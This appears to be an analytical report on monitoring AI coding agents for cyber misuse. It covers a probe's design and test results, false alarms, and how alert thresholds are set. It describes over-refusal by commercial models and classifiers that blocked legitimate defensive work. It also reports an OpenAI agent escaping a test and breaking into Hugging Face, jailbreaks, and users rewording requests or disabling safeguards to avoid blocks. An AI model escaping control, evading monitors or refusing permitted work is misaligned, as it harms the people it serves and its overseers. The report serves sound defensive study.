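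Makelov and colleagues described OpenAI's probe in November 2026 in *Training activation classifiers for safety and alignment*. According to Alfano and colleagues, the probe pools evidence over earlier tokens. Learned weights determine how much each token counts, and a decay presumably makes older tokens count for less. Alfano and colleagues trained a related probe but did not claim to reproduce OpenAI's. Their probe flagged 88.4% of harmful chunks but also 16.73% of harmless ones, a worse trade-off than the recurrent design achieved on the same data. One likely reason is that an early token with a large weight stays in the average long after the conversation has moved on.

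### Why the labels cover chunks

The adaptation and detection sessions share a harmless opening. If a trainer labeled the whole adaptation session harmful and the whole detection session harmless, and every token counted equally in training, the probe would learn to score that opening at about 50%, because half the sessions containing it are labeled harmful.

Anthropic addresses this problem by giving more weight to the tokens that the probe scores highest. The probe can then give a harmless opening a low score without a penalty and find the harm later. But a label on the whole exchange doesn't show where the harm is, so in a harmful session full of malware, the probe could just as well learn to react to the malware as to the harm.

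Chunk labels remove that ambiguity, because only the request to adapt the sample and the agent's edit count as harmful. For a chunk $c$ with label $y_c$ (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), Reflection AI's loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

$$\mathcal{L}_c=\sum_{t\in c}\alpha_t\,\ell(s_t,y_c),\qquad \alpha_t=\frac{e^{s_t/\eta}}{\sum_{j\in c}e^{s_j/\eta}},$$

where

$$\ell(s,y)=-y\log\sigma(s)-(1-y)\log\big(1-\sigma(s)\big).$$

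The function $\ell$ is the penalty at one token. It is small when the score agrees with the label and grows as the score moves further toward the wrong label. The weights $\alpha_t$ add up to 1, and a small $\eta$ puts nearly all the weight on the highest-scoring token. Reflection AI used $\eta=0.1$. At that value, the last token in a three-token chunk with logits −2, 0 and 1 would get more than 99.99% of the weight. The loss would be about 0.31 if the chunk were harmful and 1.31 if it were harmless.

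The probe's score only has to rise somewhere in a harmful chunk, so training doesn't penalize the probe for staying low on an innocent first sentence. For a harmless chunk, training pushes down the highest score, which is the one that would cause a false alarm. This makes a detection rule that quotes malware useful training material, provided somebody has labelled it harmless.

Alfano and colleagues trained otherwise identical probes on chunk labels and on session labels. They measured how well each probe ranked harmful items above harmless ones at false positive rates up to 10%, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a typical pair, the chunk-trained probe scored 0.900 on requests and 0.863 on the agent's assistance, while the session-trained probe scored 0.641 and 0.614. But the session-trained probe was slightly better at identifying whole sessions that contained harm, scoring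 0.958 against 0.947. A company may therefore not need chunk labels if it only wants to select sessions for later review, but it does need them to stop one action and let the rest of the job continue.

### How a language model labelled the data

Reflection AI used a language model to label the material because there was too much to label by hand. The model first reads the complete conversation and divides it into chunks, which can break between paragraphs, sentences or units of code. It keeps text that serves one operation together and starts a new chunk when the intent or behaviour changes. When the agent's reasoning shares a chunk with the tool call it leads to, an alert during the reasoning counts as correct, even though the agent hasn't acted yet.

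To label a chunk, the model reads the conversation up to that point and works through a fixed graph of policy questions, where each answer determines the next question. In a hypothetical example, the model might ask whether the chunk supplies an attack technique, then whether the technique also has defensive uses, then whether the purpose is offensive. When the model is unsure of an answer, it asks more specific questions or follows both branches. The chunk gets a label only if every path the model could have taken ends in the same verdict. Otherwise, the chunk stays in the conversation as context, but the probe isn't trained on it directly.

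In the test data, the labelling model left only about 100 of some 117,000 requests and pieces of assistance unlabelled. That seems low for a field where Linder and colleagues' human experts disagreed about individual prompts. It suggests that the model was rarely uncertain, though some of its labels may still have been wrong.

The training set contained 52,387 conversations and 1,041,072 labelled chunks, of which about 22% were harmful. More than half of the conversations came from deployment data, and most of the others came from an automated attacker, a language model that tried to get an agent to do harmful work. The attacker could send messages, go back and try another approach, and change tool results before the agent read them. These attempts produced many refusals, which gave the probe examples of harmless replies to harmful requests.

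Alfano and colleagues found that including real data in training helped a great deal. They compared a probe trained only on the automated attacks with one trained on a mixture of about the same size. The mixture raised the ranking score from 0.698 to 0.836 on conversations from deployment and outside vendors, and lowered it only from 0.937 to 0.930 on the automated attacks. Using a language model to imitate the tools, instead of running them, reduced performance only slightly. Accuracy was still improving at a million chunks.

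### Results on agent sessions

The main test used 6,282 sessions that the probe had not seen. Reflection AI set each detector's threshold on separate data, so that the detector flagged at most 5% of the harmless sessions in that data. Three general-purpose language models served as text monitors, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 found more of the harmful chunks than the other two. The table also includes a probe with no memory of its own.

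| | Iris Cyber Probe | Probe without memory | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks flagged | 93.1% | 83.3% | 72.7% |
| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.83% | 8.74% | 7.21% |
| Harmful sessions flagged | 94.1% | 92.7% | 92.6% |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 5.44% | 5.27% | 5.85% |

The gap between 93.1% and 72.7% somewhat overstates the probe's lead, because the probe also flagged more harmless chunks. It still ranked chunks better at matched false positive rates, scoring 0.884 against 0.781 on the scale from chance to perfect. The two performed nearly equally on whole sessions, so the probe's main advantage is in finding which part of a session is harmful. The recurrent memory contributes to this, since the share of harmful chunks the probe found was ten percentage points lower without it.

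In one test session, the probe caught a harmful request that Kimi K3 missed. The user described the job as "billing offboarding" and first asked the agent to check and list some systems. Later the user asked it to overwrite a database with random data so that nobody could recover the original. The probe raised no alert on the opening request, then flagged both the request to destroy the data and the agent's response. Kimi K3 scored those two chunks 55 and 50 out of 100, below its thresholds of 63 and 73.

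The probe locates harm less precisely than this example suggests. It flagged 0.80% of chunks in harmless sessions but 21.0% of the chunks labelled harmless in harmful sessions. Alfano and colleagues looked at some of these and thought many did contain harm that the labelling model had missed. If so, the probe was more accurate than these figures suggest. Alternatively, the probe's memory of a harmful request may raise its scores on later chunks, so it could wrongly flag a user who had gone back to honest work.

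Its first alert came in the first harmful chunk in 56% of harmful sessions, earlier in 10%, and later in 28%. The remaining 6% had no alert. In the late cases, at least one harmful request or piece of assistance had already gone through, so even a correct alert may come after the agent has handed over something useful.

The probe flagged 2.48% of harmless sessions from the automated attacks, 6.93% of those from deployment data, and about 19% of those from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. The Gray Swan figure has a large margin of error.

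All these percentages measure agreement with the labelling model, which gave the probe an advantage because it learned from a million of that model's labels. It could pick up the model's tendencies, including its mistakes. The text monitors received the written policy and made one quick judgement per chunk. The labelling process was itself a slow, expensive text monitor that took several calls per chunk. An operator reviewing stored sessions could use it directly.

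### Where text monitors did better

The text monitors raised fewer false alarms than the probe on ordinary programming. Alfano and colleagues ran the detectors on 3,217 harmless sessions from SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues' collection of real coding work. The probe flagged 18 sessions (0.56%), while the three language models each flagged between 0% and 0.09%.

However, the two kinds of detector had different tasks. The probe scored every token in sessions of up to a million tokens, and a single high score was enough to trigger a flag. The language models gave one score to a whole session, or to each large part of a very long one, so they had far fewer chances to make a mistake. They could also judge earlier steps in light of what came later. With a stricter threshold, the probe flagged 0.09%, but it then found only 65.0% of harmful chunks in the main test.

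Text monitors also did better on single requests when false alarms had to be rare. The test used 1,000 harmful requests about known attack techniques and 750 harmless ones that models tend to refuse by mistake, all from CyberSecEval, a set of security prompts from Meta.

| Detector | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Iris Cyber Probe | 78.7% | 5.73% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 76.7% | 3.33% |
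| Kimi K3 | 75.5% | 2.93% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 74.8% | 2.27% |

The probe found a few more of the harmful requests than the text monitor did, but it flagged about twice as many harmless ones. This matters for defenders because the harmless prompts are about security and look suspicious. The probe's memory doesn't help on a single prompt, and a large language model has much more security knowledge than a classifier with 350,000 parameters. This comparison is the best argument in the results for having a text monitor check the probe's alerts before anyone acts on them.

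The probe did well on recorded attacks. Gray Swan's automated attacker had made 15,507 attempts to get harmful help from Beam, and 1,282 had succeeded. When Reflection AI replayed the successful attempts, the probe flagged 1,171 before the answer began and another 24 during the answer. If every flagged attack is counted as blocked, the success rate falls from 8.27% to 0.56%. The probe missed at least one successful attack for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours tested.

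A real attacker would probably do better than Gray Swan's, which had no feedback from the probe and so couldn't learn which wording avoided an alert. Gray Swan had also supplied some of the training conversations, so the probe may have been trained on attacks in a similar style.

### What the probe costs to run

The Iris Cyber Probe needs about 690,000 arithmetic operations per token, while Kimi K3 needs roughly 300,000 times as many for each new token it reads. The text monitor also has to go back over the earlier conversation each time it scores a chunk, although it can reuse most of its earlier computation. The probe carries its memory forward and processes each token once.

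The measured overhead is higher than the calculated overhead because the system has to move activations to the probe and wait for scores. Alfano and colleagues served Beam on four graphics processors (GPUs) and withheld text from users until its scores arrived. These were the results with 64 simultaneous users.

| | No probe | Probe on a shared GPU | Probe on a fifth GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of output | None | 4.8% | 0.6% |
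| Median time to complete a response | 3.16 s | 3.72 s | 3.50 s |

The 0.6% figure doesn't account for the extra hardware. Five GPUs produced 99.4% of the original output, which is about 20% less per GPU. An operator who is short of GPUs would lose less output by letting the probe share one, although sharing raised the median wait for a reply's first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

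## What false alarms cost defenders and developers

A monitor uses computing power, and it also wastes time and creates extra work whenever it stops an honest user. The best-documented case is Hugging Face's investigation of a break-in in July 2026. The intruder at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, was the OpenAI agent that had escaped from a test.

The agent left a log of more than 17,000 actions. Hugging Face used language models to rebuild the timeline from the log, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. When the commercial providers' guardrails blocked the attack data, the team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines.

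Hugging Face published its first account on July 16 and a technical report on July 27. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the technical report at length. The investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from July 9 to July 13 and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. The agent had split up and encrypted its payloads, and GLM-5.2 helped the team decipher most of them. The report also named the commercial models, Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the complaint was that the guardrails treated analyzing an exploit the same as launching one.

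The refusals changed which model the team used, but how much harm they did is harder to establish. Hugging Face's first account, from July 16, includes no count of blocked requests or estimate of lost time. Hugging Face wrote there that AI analysis had taken hours where such work usually takes days. Cisco Talos later wrote that the refusals delayed the response. That is likely, since changing models during an incident takes time, but Hugging Face didn't mention a delay in its first account.

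The refusals probably can't explain why the intruder had a whole weekend inside the network, because the investigators were already shutting the intrusion down when they recovered the agent's logs. noze attributes the slow reaction to Hugging Face's own alerts, which should have risen in priority as they accumulated but didn't.

One benefit of the move was that no attack data or stolen credentials left the company's systems. Hugging Face advises other defenders to vet a capable model and have it ready before an incident, but adds that this is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The company was lucky that GLM-5.2 was available. Fortune (2026) noted that the model had come out only in mid-June, and observers rated it level with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

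### Refusals in a defence competition

A separate monitor can block a request, or the model itself can refuse it, and Hugging Face's wording could describe either. In a study published in March 2026, Campbell and colleagues measured model refusals using prompts that student defenders wrote in a competition. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%, for an overall rate of 12.2%. Refusal rates differed more between tasks than between models.

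| Task | Prompts refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The zero for log analysis looks odd, since Hugging Face's log analysis was blocked. This is partly because Campbell and colleagues assigned each prompt to the first category whose keywords it matched, and log analysis came last. A question about a log that mentioned malware, a breach or a password would have counted under another task. Hugging Face also had to submit the actual payloads, while a student can ask how to search a log without pasting any of the attack.

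Wording greatly affected how often the models refused. They refused 11.2% of prompts that contained none of 11 offensive-security terms, such as "exploit" or "payload", and 30.5% of prompts that contained one. They refused 50.0% of prompts that contained such a term and also stated that the work was authorised.

That last figure is based on very few prompts. The published percentages are consistent with 118 prompts that contained an offensive term, 10 that also mentioned authorisation, and 5 refusals among those 10. The evidence for the wider pattern is stronger. Across the whole collection, the models refused 21.8% of prompts that claimed authorisation and 11.6% of those that didn't.

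The researchers also rewrote refused prompts to remove the claim of authorisation, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. But because they rewrote only refused prompts, the rate couldn't have risen, and some of the drop might have come from asking again.

The models seem to respond to a prompt's general resemblance to harmful requests, and may not be reacting to the offensive-security terms themselves. A classifier that used only the presence of those terms and of authorisation claims barely predicted refusals, scoring 0.572 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One that used a numerical representation of the whole prompt scored 0.827. A defender who replaces one alarming word may therefore still get a refusal.

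Whether a refusal was a mistake depends on the policy. In one example, a user training a competition team asked Llama for a tool that would scan every web application on a network and try default passwords every five seconds. Llama refused, then complied when the request was reworded. Campbell and colleagues count this as a wrongful refusal because the request came from a defender. The refusal would be correct under Anthropic's categories for Fable 5, which class credential attacks as high-risk dual use.

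The refusals were also counted roughly, by a program that searched for phrases such as "I'm unable to". It found refusals in 50% of a sample of 200 replies, while human readers found them in 35%. Campbell and colleagues' agreement figures imply that about 35 of the 100 replies the program counted as refusals were not refusals, and that about 5 of the 100 it counted as help were refusals. If the sample deliberately included equal numbers of each, as the 50% suggests, the two errors nearly cancel in the full collection, and the overall refusal rate stays at about 12%. The reported rates are therefore not necessarily upper bounds, as the paper concludes they are. Comparisons between tasks are less secure, because the errors may not cancel within each task.

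Campbell and colleagues describe a plan to compare each team's refusal rate with its competition score but report no result, so the study doesn't show how the refusals affected the teams.

### Complaints about Opus 4.7 and Fable 5

Most complaints about recent products concern blocks by separate classifiers. Complaints rose sharply in April 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 with stricter cyber safeguards than Opus 4.6. SC Media, drawing on The Register, describes more than 30 reports on GitHub that month from Claude Code users who were blocked under the usage policy while doing seemingly harmless work. Some reports involved cybersecurity teaching material, but others involved structural biology or prompts in Russian.

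In a forum thread, *Opus 4.7 "blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy"*, users of Cursor, a coding tool that offers Anthropic's models, described being blocked. One said it happened when they changed a setting from true to false. Another, who was building a work scheduler for an assembly line, gave up after the message "hello!" was blocked. Cursor's representative said that Anthropic's filter scans the whole chat and the codebase, so even a harmless message can trigger it. That would explain the block on "hello!", though several users suspected a fault in Cursor instead.

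One person in the Cursor thread concluded that the block was right, because the request could have looked like an attempt to build bias into a system. The block stopped after the user explained the purpose. Other users had nothing to explain, including one who had asked for trivial edits and couldn't think of anything to add that would make them look more innocent.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says the checks on its later Opus models cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and memory. Text the user never typed can therefore trigger a fallback, in which a less capable model answers the request. If the user switches back, the same text may trigger another fallback.

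Fable 5 drew similar complaints when it came out on June 9. Valentina Palmiotti, a researcher at IBM's X-Force security group, objected that it rejected anything even loosely related to security, "[e]ven innocuous tasks like reading a blog post" (The Context, *Fable's Guardrails Are Blocking the Security Researchers Who Want to Use It*, 2026). Hyrax (2026) relays a developer's finding that the name of a connected tool server or the words in the developer's standing instructions could trigger the guardrails, whatever the user had asked for. A security agent usually has security terms in both places in every session.

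Anthropic replies that broad blocking made a general release possible. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company explains that it knowingly accepted more false positives, through a wider safety margin, so that it could offer the model's other abilities widely. By this reasoning, a security researcher whom Fable 5 keeps interrupting should compare those interruptions with having no access to the model. People who never do security work benefit more, because they get the model and encounter few of the blocks.

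A miss soon disrupted users' work far more than the interruptions had. Researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that demonstrated an exploit. The US government learned of this and imposed export controls on June 12. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, and Fable 5 didn't return until July 1. In Anthropic's tests, less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and wrote the same demonstration. Users lost almost three weeks of access because of the government's reaction, not an attack, but a company deciding how much to block has to consider both risks.

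Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often in routine coding and debugging. Hugging Face's investigators turned to Fable about two weeks after the model returned.

### The Codex regression

Users complained about two separate safeguards in OpenAI's Codex during the same months. The first is a classifier that looks for cyber misuse and can reroute a request to a weaker model or hide the reply. Vaughan (2026), in *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, found at least ten substantial complaints about it on the project's public issue tracker between April and July 2026, from people doing server administration, government work and defensive security. One user called the Codex app "operationally unusable" for defence. Another reported that false positives had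 interfered with the verification meant to loosen the safeguards.

A later article, *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (Vaughan, 2026), lists more tasks that had set off the warning banner, such as assessing a known flaw in a software dependency and writing a fuzz harness, a program that feeds software unusual input to find bugs.

The second safeguard is Auto-review, also called Guardian, which checks the agent's riskier actions. On July 9, OpenAI released version 0.144.0 of the Codex command-line tool with a new Auto-review prompt. According to Vaughan, Auto-review then started treating ordinary git pushes to private repositories as data theft. (A git push uploads a developer's changes to a shared copy of the code.) It also reportedly flagged publishing a software package as a supply-chain attack and routinely replacing credentials as credential harvesting. OpenAI restored the old prompt four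 days later in version 0.144.2.

In the release note for 0.144.2, as Vaughan quotes it, OpenAI confirms that it was "rolling back a prompting regression", but the quoted note doesn't mention git pushes. Vaughan's source for the git push errors is the release notes for version 0.144.0, which are unlikely to include complaints about that same version. The evidence for the rollback is therefore stronger than the evidence for those errors. The errors are still plausible, because OpenAI designed Auto-review to stop an agent from sending private data to untrusted destinations, and a git push sends private code to another computer.

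A false alarm from Auto-review doesn't imply that the user is an attacker, although Vaughan treats the two safeguards as one problem. Auto-review had also rarely interrupted users. In a snapshot of OpenAI's internal use that Trębacz and colleagues give as an illustration, 9,280 of 10,000 actions ran inside the agent's restricted environment and needed no review. Auto-review denied 7 of the other 720. The agent found a safer way to continue after 4 of those denials and stopped to wait for a person after the other 3.

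The episode is still a warning for anyone who runs a text monitor, because a bad edit to the monitor's prompt affects every user who gets the update. The monitor could suddenly start blocking actions as common as a git push, even though neither the users nor their code had changed.

### From complaints to rates

These complaints don't show how often false alarms occur. Thirty GitHub reports could come from thirty thousand sessions or thirty million, and nobody knows what share of affected users file one. Users also judge for themselves whether their work was harmless, and they usually can't see what triggered the block. A jump in complaints after a release is better evidence, especially when a project that had run for weeks on Opus 4.6 failed immediately on Opus 4.7. But a release also brings more users, more attention and new bugs, any of which could increase complaints.

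Complaints help operators find the kinds of error a monitor makes. For example, a single report of a block on "hello!" is enough to justify checking how the monitor handles earlier material in the conversation.

Developers have session counts that outsiders lack, but they have published little. Tech Jacks Solutions reports an early figure from Anthropic that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions had a fallback on average. This figure includes correct flags as well as mistakes, and it is little help in estimating how often security users were interrupted. For example, if 2% of sessions were security work and all of them had a fallback, along with 3% of other sessions, the overall figure would still be only 4.9%.

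Anthropic evidently considers its cyber classifier more error-prone than its classifiers for biology, the development of frontier language models, and distillation (in this case, attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning), though it gives no numbers. It charges for requests blocked before any output in those three categories, and cites their low false positive rates, its lowest as of September 2026, as part of the reason. It doesn't charge for cyber requests blocked at the same stage.

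### Who bears the cost

A refusal delays incident responders when they have least time to spare, because they have to get another model running, check that it's good enough and submit the evidence again. A company that follows Hugging Face's advice and prepares a model beforehand avoids most of that delay, but it pays for the preparation even if it never has an incident.

A person who gets a refusal can rephrase the request, but Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent may fail silently and leave a system exposed while reporting the task complete. Anthropic's API can make this worse because it responds to a blocked request with status code 200, which normally means success, along with a reason for stopping. A program that checks only the status code will continue as if it had received an answer.

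Developers can set up a fallback to a weaker model, but Hyrax points out that retries and continuations after a tool call build their own requests and may omit the setting. A working fallback can still cause trouble if a company's security policy approves only the original model. Sometimes the job stops entirely. Aident's *Codex Security Says "This Content Can't Be Shown"?* describes a user whose defensive scan of their own Python repository ended during validation, the stage that checks whether suspected flaws are real.

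Wrongly suspending an account harms the user more than blocking a request, because it can end all of that person's work with the agent. There is little public evidence about wrongful suspensions. In *Possible False Positive Detection During a Codex Development Workflow* (2026), a developer who used Codex at home while connected to an office computer guessed that this pattern had led OpenAI to act against the account. Some Codex users also report warnings that their accounts have been flagged for high-risk cyber activity, but a warning isn't a suspension. Neither kind of report shows how often honest users lose access.

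False alarms also harm the monitor's operator, because they change how honest people write. Vaughan advises developers to avoid words that set off the classifier, for instance by asking the agent to fix a "credential-leak issue" instead of a "token exfiltration vulnerability". He also suggests moving security instructions out of the chat and into a project file. Criminals have used both neutral wording and instruction files, so these become less useful signs of an attack as more honest users adopt them. Aident instead tells users not to resend a blocked request in euphemisms or code, and to save the details for a report to OpenAI.

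Reviewers handle the alerts that are not resolved automatically. Suppose a provider handles a million sessions a day, 100 of which serve an attack. Its detector flags 0.56% of harmless sessions, the Iris Cyber Probe's rate on ordinary programming, and 94.1% of harmful ones, the probe's rate on its main test. The detector would raise about 5,700 alerts a day, of which 94 would be correct. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about 950 hours, the work of nearly 120 people on eight-hour days. Each reviewer would clear about 60 harmless sessions for every real attack, and so would have good reason to expect the next session to be harmless.

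A block can occasionally be useful to a defender. CrowdStrike's *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities*, published in October 2026, describes "Guardrail-Based Vulnerability Discovery", in which defenders treat a guardrail's intervention as a possible sign of a problem in their own systems. If an agent reviewed a hundred functions and the guardrail stopped it at one, that function might deserve a closer look. But if the guardrail also stops "hello!", defenders would end up looking for flaws that aren't there. Before investigating a block, a defender could remove the suspect code and repeat the request to check whether the code triggered it. An attacker with a copy of the same software could also learn from the block.

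### The "safety penalty" and the cost of misses

Cisco Talos argues that refusals impose a "safety penalty" on defenders, slowing them down while attackers use unconstrained models at machine speed. Security teams also accept a provider's restrictions without getting a more capable model, because open-weight models are catching up. And a provider can suddenly disrupt a team's work with an update. Talos recommends that companies first measure how often their AI tools refuse legitimate work. They could then run private models, or automatically reroute refused prompts to their own unconstrained model.

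There is good evidence that updates can disrupt people who have changed nothing, since Opus 4.7 and Codex 0.144.0 both did. There is also some evidence that users then switch to other models. Hugging Face did, and *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack*, published in The Batch, reports that its writer's team recently had a similar experience with closed models.

Users can also avoid a safeguard without changing models. Trębacz and colleagues found that frequent approval requests led Codex users to switch to Full Access mode, which removes the restrictions on what the agent can do. A sizeable minority of users inside OpenAI had kept the restrictions but allowed every command that began with "python", which exempts almost anything an agent could write as a Python program. One user had given Codex standing approval to run a second copy of itself with its protections off.

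When a user moves to a private model, the original provider can no longer monitor the work. This does no harm when the user is an honest incident responder, and it may protect customers' data. But the provider loses ordinary security sessions that it could have used to correct its false positives. An unconstrained model inside a company also creates a risk, because an intruder or dishonest employee who gains access to it will face no misuse safeguards unless the company has added some.

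Safeguards on commercial AI products still hinder some attackers. The criminals whose prompt logs Talos studied could have used an open-weight model, but they chose commercial products and made up cover stories to get past refusals. This fits poorly with Talos's description of attackers working freely on unconstrained models.

The developers' case for accepting false alarms depends on how much harm the blocks prevent, which is hard to measure. Anthropic (2026) reports that, apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse cases it describes from December 2025 to August 2026 involved Fable or Mythos-class models. We would expect this if broad blocking worked. However, Fable 5 was generally available for less than three months of that period, and Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, so they aren't representative. Criminals may also have preferred cheaper models.

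The Hugging Face intrusion is evidence of what can happen without a monitor. OpenAI's technical report on the incident concludes that the system-level guardrails the company uses in production would have detected the attack as unsafe, but OpenAI had evidently not relied on them in the internal test. A false alarm that interrupted the test would have delayed OpenAI's researchers somewhat. Without any alarm, the attack led to a break-in at another company and days of work for its staff.

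Providers can allow some defensive tasks without giving attackers much help. Hugging Face did its analysis with a model that anyone can download, so the commercial providers denied attackers very little by blocking the same work. Blocking is more useful when a model can do something that freely available models can't, such as finding and exploiting flaws at the level of Mythos 5. Providers could permit more log analysis and malware decoding without losing that protection if their monitors could distinguish those tasks from building a new attack.

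## Setting thresholds and choosing what an alert does

An operator who can't make a monitor more accurate still has to choose the score that triggers an alert and what the alert does. These choices depend on each other, because a threshold that is too low for suspending accounts may be fine for logging sessions.

### Errors over a long session

Suppose a monitor checks every step of a harmless session and has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm at each one. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ steps is

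$$1-(1-0.001)^n.$$

Some honest users' sessions reach 500 steps. A monitor that wrongly flags one harmless step in every 1,000 would interrupt about 39% of those sessions, assuming its errors are independent. To reduce that to 1%, the operator would need a false alarm rate fifty times lower, about one in 50,000 steps.

This estimate is only a guide because it assumes that errors at different steps are independent. In principle, an average rate of 0.1% per step could produce false alarms in anywhere from 0.1% to 50% of 500-step sessions. The share of sessions would be 0.1% if the errors filled every step of the sessions they occurred in, and 50% if no session had more than one error.

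Real errors tend to cluster. For example, 1% of sessions might contain a malware sample that gives every step a 10% chance of a false alarm, while the other sessions never have false alarms. The average is still 0.1% per step, but false alarms occur in only about 1% of sessions. Each of those sessions would have about 50 false alarms, so the analysts in them could hardly work.

The operator therefore can't work out the session rate from the step rate and has to measure it. One way is to replay a large set of harmless sessions, record the highest score in each, and set the threshold so that only a tolerable share of those scores exceeds it. With 10,000 sessions and a tolerance of 0.5%, 50 sessions would have a highest score above the threshold. The monitor can still raise an alert during a session, at the first step where the score exceeds the threshold.

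Long sessions have more chances to produce a high score, so a threshold set on short sessions will flag too many long ones. Raising the threshold as a session grows would correct this, but an attacker could then pad the session with harmless work before starting the attack. It is safer to set the threshold by replaying sessions of the same length as real ones. The operator should separately check how often the threshold flags malware analysts' sessions.

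### The base-rate problem

Even with a well-measured session threshold, most alerts will probably be false, because misuse is rare. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) shows this effect for systems that monitor computers for break-ins. In its example, 20 of a million daily audit records belonged to intrusions. Even a detector that caught all 20 would need a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 records for two-thirds of its alerts to be right.

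The same reasoning applies to agents. This example assumes that one session in 10,000 involves misuse and that a monitor catches 90% of those sessions. The Iris Cyber Probe gives two possible false positive rates for whole sessions, 0.56% on ordinary programming and 5.44% on its main test.

| Per million sessions | At 0.56% | At 5.44% |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 90 | 90 |
| Misusing sessions missed | 10 | 10 |
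| False alarms | About 5,600 | About 54,400 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 1.6% | 0.17% |

Both rates come from one probe at one setting, but they differ almost tenfold because they were measured on different harmless sessions. The lower rate comes from open-source developers' everyday coding, and the higher one from a test set that mixed deployment data with material from automated attackers. Without a description of the sessions, either rate is little help in estimating how many false alarms to expect.

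A small group of users can account for a large share of false alarms. If 10% of sessions resembled the main test and 90% resembled ordinary programming, the overall false-alarm rate would be about 1.05%, or 10,500 per million sessions. Just over half of those false alarms would come from the 10% of sessions that resembled the main test.

The share of alerts that are correct also depends on how common misuse is, which operators rarely know. If one session in 1,000 involved misuse, ten times the rate assumed here, about 14% of alerts would be correct at the lower false positive rate.

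Raising the threshold helps only to a limited extent. For half the alerts to be correct under the original assumptions, the monitor could flag only about 90 harmless sessions in a million, or 0.009%. At its stricter threshold, the Iris Cyber Probe still flagged 0.09% of ordinary programming sessions, ten times that rate, and found only 65% of harmful chunks on its main test.

Adding a second check raises the share of correct alerts more. Suppose a text monitor reads every alert in the 0.56% case and upholds 95% of the true ones and 2% of the false ones. That leaves about 86 true alerts and 112 false ones, so 43% are correct. The 2% figure is optimistic, though, because the two monitors may make the same mistakes. For example, both could wrongly flag a detection rule full of malware strings.

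### Anthropic's safety margin

With so many false alarms already, it may seem odd that a company would block more harmless requests on purpose. This can make sense if a block costs an honest user little and a miss could do great damage. Let $p$ be the probability that a flagged item is harmful, $b$ the harm that the response prevents if it is, and $c$ the harm that the response does to an honest user if it isn't. Responding does more good than harm when

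$$p\,b>(1-p)\,c,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{c}{b+c}.$$

If a correct block prevents 100 times as much harm as a mistaken one causes, blocking is worthwhile whenever a request's probability $p$ of being harmful is above about 1%. Of the requests blocked right at that threshold, 99 in every 100 would be harmless.

Anthropic builds a safety margin into its classifiers by setting them to trigger on some requests that it knows are probably harmless, so that a request, in its words, "has to look very clearly safe" to get through. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

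The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, many of which unblock only one specific behaviour. If the blocked area extends well beyond the harmful requests, a jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier will usually unblock only requests in the margin. Anthropic judged that all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by June 30 were of this minor kind.

The margin burdens defenders more than other users, because it covers the harmless requests that most resemble harmful ones, and those come largely from defenders. Anthropic acknowledges that the margin overlaps considerably with low-risk dual-use work, and expects it to cause most blocks on benign work such as debugging and log analysis.

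### From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2

Anthropic changed Fable's cyber safeguards three times in the five months after launch.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Newly permitted work | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Fable 5 launches | | Safeguards of all kinds trigger in under 5% of sessions on average |
| June 30 | Stricter cyber classifier | None | More flags on harmless coding and debugging |
| September 1 | Fable 5.1 | Finding vulnerabilities in source code | About 60% fewer cyber interventions per Claude Code session |
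| November 9 | Fable 5.2 | None reported | About 60% fewer cyber blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing |

The launch figure covered three sets of classifiers, for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation. Anthropic said at the time that it had tuned them conservatively to release the model quickly. *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release*, by the software company Box, relays a report from a researcher at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, that ordinary incident response, detection engineering and basic forensics all went to the weaker Opus 4.8 in initial testing.

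The June 30 classifier was a response to the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers found. Anthropic considered the technique a borderline case that gave access only to routine defensive work. By the company's own account, then, the stricter classifier prevented little harm directly and made the model worse for ordinary programmers. But it helped resolve the dispute with the US government that had taken the model offline.

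The September figure is harder to interpret. In the summary of its release announcement, Anthropic reports that the new safeguards "block 60% fewer false positives", but further down it promises Claude Code users around 60% fewer interventions per session. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* also describes the change as fewer interventions. False positives and interventions are different quantities, because some interventions are correct under the policy. When a company permits work that it used to block, interventions fall even if the classifier is no better at telling attackers from defenders.

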